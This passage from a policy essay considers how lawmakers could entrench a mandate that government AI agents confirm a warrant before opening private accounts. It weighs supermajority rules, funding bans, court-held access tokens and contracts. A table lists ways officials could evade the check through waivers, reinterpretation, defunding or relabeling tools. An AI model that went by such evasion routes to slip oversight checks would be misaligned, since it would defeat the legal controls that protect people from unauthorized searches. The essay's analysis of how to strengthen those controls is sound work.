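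*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes how politicians build this kind of support on purpose. They can pass policies that strengthen their allies, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body that favors their side. President Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the public pension program, so that opponents would find it politically impossible to repeal. Congress can legally abolish it by majority vote, but too many people depend on it.

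*Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's related theory of "superstatutes," laws that grow out of successful social movements and become entrenched as agencies carry them out. The theory is easier to apply to old laws than new ones, because a law qualifies as a superstatute partly by lasting. Still, it suggests giving some groups a reason to defend an authorization mandate, such as court clerks who would run the warrant records, suppliers who would sell the gateways, and defense lawyers who would use the logs. However, the suppliers might also lobby to keep a bad version of the check.

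### Raising the votes needed

A constitutional amendment is the surest protection against repeal by an ordinary majority, but no federal amendment proposed after 1971 has been ratified. State constitutions are often easier to amend, as the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week* points out. In 2020, Michigan voters amended theirs to require a warrant for electronic data and communications. Amendments don't enforce themselves, however, and *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) treats the ability of constitutional arrangements to withstand opposition as something that needs explaining.

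No single national parliament can repeal an EU rule. Hungary can't repeal the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition, for example, though it could pass a law that conflicts with the ban. The EU can still change its own rules, as it did when it postponed those on facial recognition in recorded footage. A US treaty would offer weaker protection. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but a later statute can override it in American courts, even though the United States would still be breaking its promise to other governments. Other governments also have little reason to demand a treaty about how the FBI searches Americans' email.

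The Senate's rules offer more practical protection. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting. Posner and Vermeule call this combination a classic entrenchment. A bill to repeal the mandate would therefore usually need support from both parties. But in 2013 and 2017, simple majorities reinterpreted the rule on ending debate so that they could confirm nominees without 60 votes, and a future majority could do the same for legislation.

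Congress could also specify that no later law overrides the mandate unless that law names the mandate and expressly overrides it. The National Emergencies Act has a clause like this. Such a clause wouldn't stop a majority that openly wanted repeal, but it would make the check harder to weaken through a vague sentence in a long spending bill.

### Money, expiry dates and state laws

A funding ban would forbid agencies to spend money on any AI agent that opens private accounts without the legal-authority check. Officials who ran one anyway would violate the Antideficiency Act. If the ban is in an annual spending law, Congress has to renew it every year, but such a ban can last for decades. Congress first passed the Hyde Amendment, which bars most federal funding of abortion, in 1976 and has kept renewing it. Still, a new majority could end a ban of this kind by leaving it out of the next spending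 bill.

Congress could instead make the agencies' power to search with AI agents depend on the check, so that the power would end if the check did. It could also set a date on which the power expires, so agencies that want to keep it would have to return to Congress. Posner and Vermeule note that nobody disputes Congress's right to set expiry dates, although such dates also affect what later legislatures must do. However, a later Congress could renew the power and drop the check in the same bill. Surveillance can also continue after the power behind it expires, as it did under an existing court approval when Section 702 lapsed in 2026. A mandate should therefore cut off the AI agents' access on the day the power expires.

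Parallel laws in many states would be harder to repeal than a single law, because opponents would have to win in each legislature. Virginia's reversal left the laws in Massachusetts and Washington State intact. If enough states required the check, suppliers might include it in every product. But states generally can't control how federal agencies do their work, and Congress can override state laws on many subjects.

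### Supervisors whom the president can fire

Another option is to create an independent commission to inspect government AI agents and suspend those that skip the check. Until recently, Congress could have protected the commissioners from being fired over a policy disagreement. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. President Trump had fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was inconsistent with his priorities. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 precedent allowing such protections.

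The majority held that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, and the president to the people. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR that every agency must belong to one of the three branches. Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits," according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

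The ruling leaves some questions open, including the status of certain specialized courts. On the same day, the Court ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whom Trump had tried to fire. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that decision narrow. The decision relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI commission would lack. A commission that could shut down the FBI's software would probably be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its members.

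Congress can still regulate how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes minority-party votes. These rules would work best if the check stayed on by default and the commission had to approve any waiver. If the president fired the members who objected, the commission would then have too few members to approve a waiver, and the check would remain. Empty seats would disable the check if the commission had to vote to enforce it.

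Courts are a safer choice for the most important step. The president can't fire a federal judge, and judges already decide whether to issue warrants, so a court could also control the digital tokens that let an agent open a mailbox. GAO could do less. Congress can remove its head, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that he therefore can't carry out executive functions.

### Contracts and software as gravel

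Long contracts can make repeal expensive. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised favorable accounting rules to savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress changed the rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises. A ten-year contract for AI agents that check for warrants might similarly discourage a later government from removing the check. But most federal purchasing contracts let the government end them early at limited cost, and a supplier has little reason to refuse to remove the check if the agency offers to pay for the change.

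Training the check into a model would also cause some delay after a repeal, since engineers would have to retrain the model to remove the check and then test it again. The delay might be short, because retraining takes much less work than building a new model.

The check would be harder to remove if several organizations shared control of it. If the court issues the tokens and the email provider won't open a mailbox without one, a new administration would have to get both to change their software. Software that is hard to change is usually a nuisance, as the FBI's old search program is, but here the delay would give opponents of a repeal time to object. It would also take longer to fix a faulty check.

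### Weakening the rule without a vote

Posner and Vermeule list several ways to get around the bicycle ban without repealing it. A legislature could define a bicycle as a two-wheeled vehicle made before 1900, tell park police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area." Officials could weaken an authorization mandate in similar ways, often without asking the legislature.

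| Method | Precedent | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| Waive the check | Agencies' chief AI officers can waive safeguards for high-impact AI | Short waivers that a judge must approve |
| Reinterpret the law | The Pentagon claimed a "constitutional exception" in Los Angeles | Publish the legal opinion before anyone relies on it |
| Leave the inspector without money or staff | The privacy oversight board lacked enough members to vote on its 2026 report | Let a court and GAO read the logs too |
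| Narrow a definition | The Energy Department relabeled two AI tools as not high-impact | Define the trigger as opening an account, whatever the tool is called |

Posner and Vermeule aren't very worried about evasion, because courts deal with it under every kind of law. That is reasonable for a rule about cycling in a park, where anyone can see the cyclists, but less reassuring for secret searches, because a court can reject a strained definition only if someone with standing to sue finds out about it. Publishing waivers and legal opinions may therefore protect the mandate more than a supermajority rule would.

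### Whether later majorities should be free to change it

A serious democratic objection to protecting a mandate from repeal is that later voters may be unable to remove one that works badly. Suppose that in 2032 the courts' warrant records keep going offline, AI agents refuse lawful searches, and a kidnapped child dies. Voters elect a Congress that promises to remove the check, but it falls short of the supermajority it needs. Voters cannot punish the people who wrote the rule, because they left office years ago. The new majority has also seen the agents at work for several years, while the original drafters had to guess how they would perform. The objection is especially strong for AI because the technology changes quickly.

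Entrenchment may not provide stability. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues that if voters' views keep moving in one direction, entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as ordinary law and less popular. Virginia's reversal could be an example of democracy working. Legislators tried a near-ban, changed their minds and wrote new rules, which their successors can change.

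Supporters of a mandate can answer that it leaves later Congresses free to change what the government may do. If the Congress of 2032 wants to let police read email on less evidence, it can change the warrant law, and the AI agent will check for the new kind of order. The check stops only officials who ignore the law that the current majority has chosen to keep. It also helps a future majority of voters change the government, because a president whose AI agents can secretly read the opposition's email has an advantage in the next election.

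I find this reply convincing for the basic duty to check, but less so for the details. The Senate's 60-vote rule is also procedural, yet it often stops majorities from passing the laws they want. A rule about which records count as proof of a warrant can likewise block searches that a later majority considers lawful and urgent.

Congress could therefore give its strongest protection to one short rule that a government AI system must confirm whatever authority the law currently requires. Record formats, test scores and caps on emergency searches could stay in regulations that are easier to change. A later majority could still repeal the rule, but it should have to do so by name and in a public vote.
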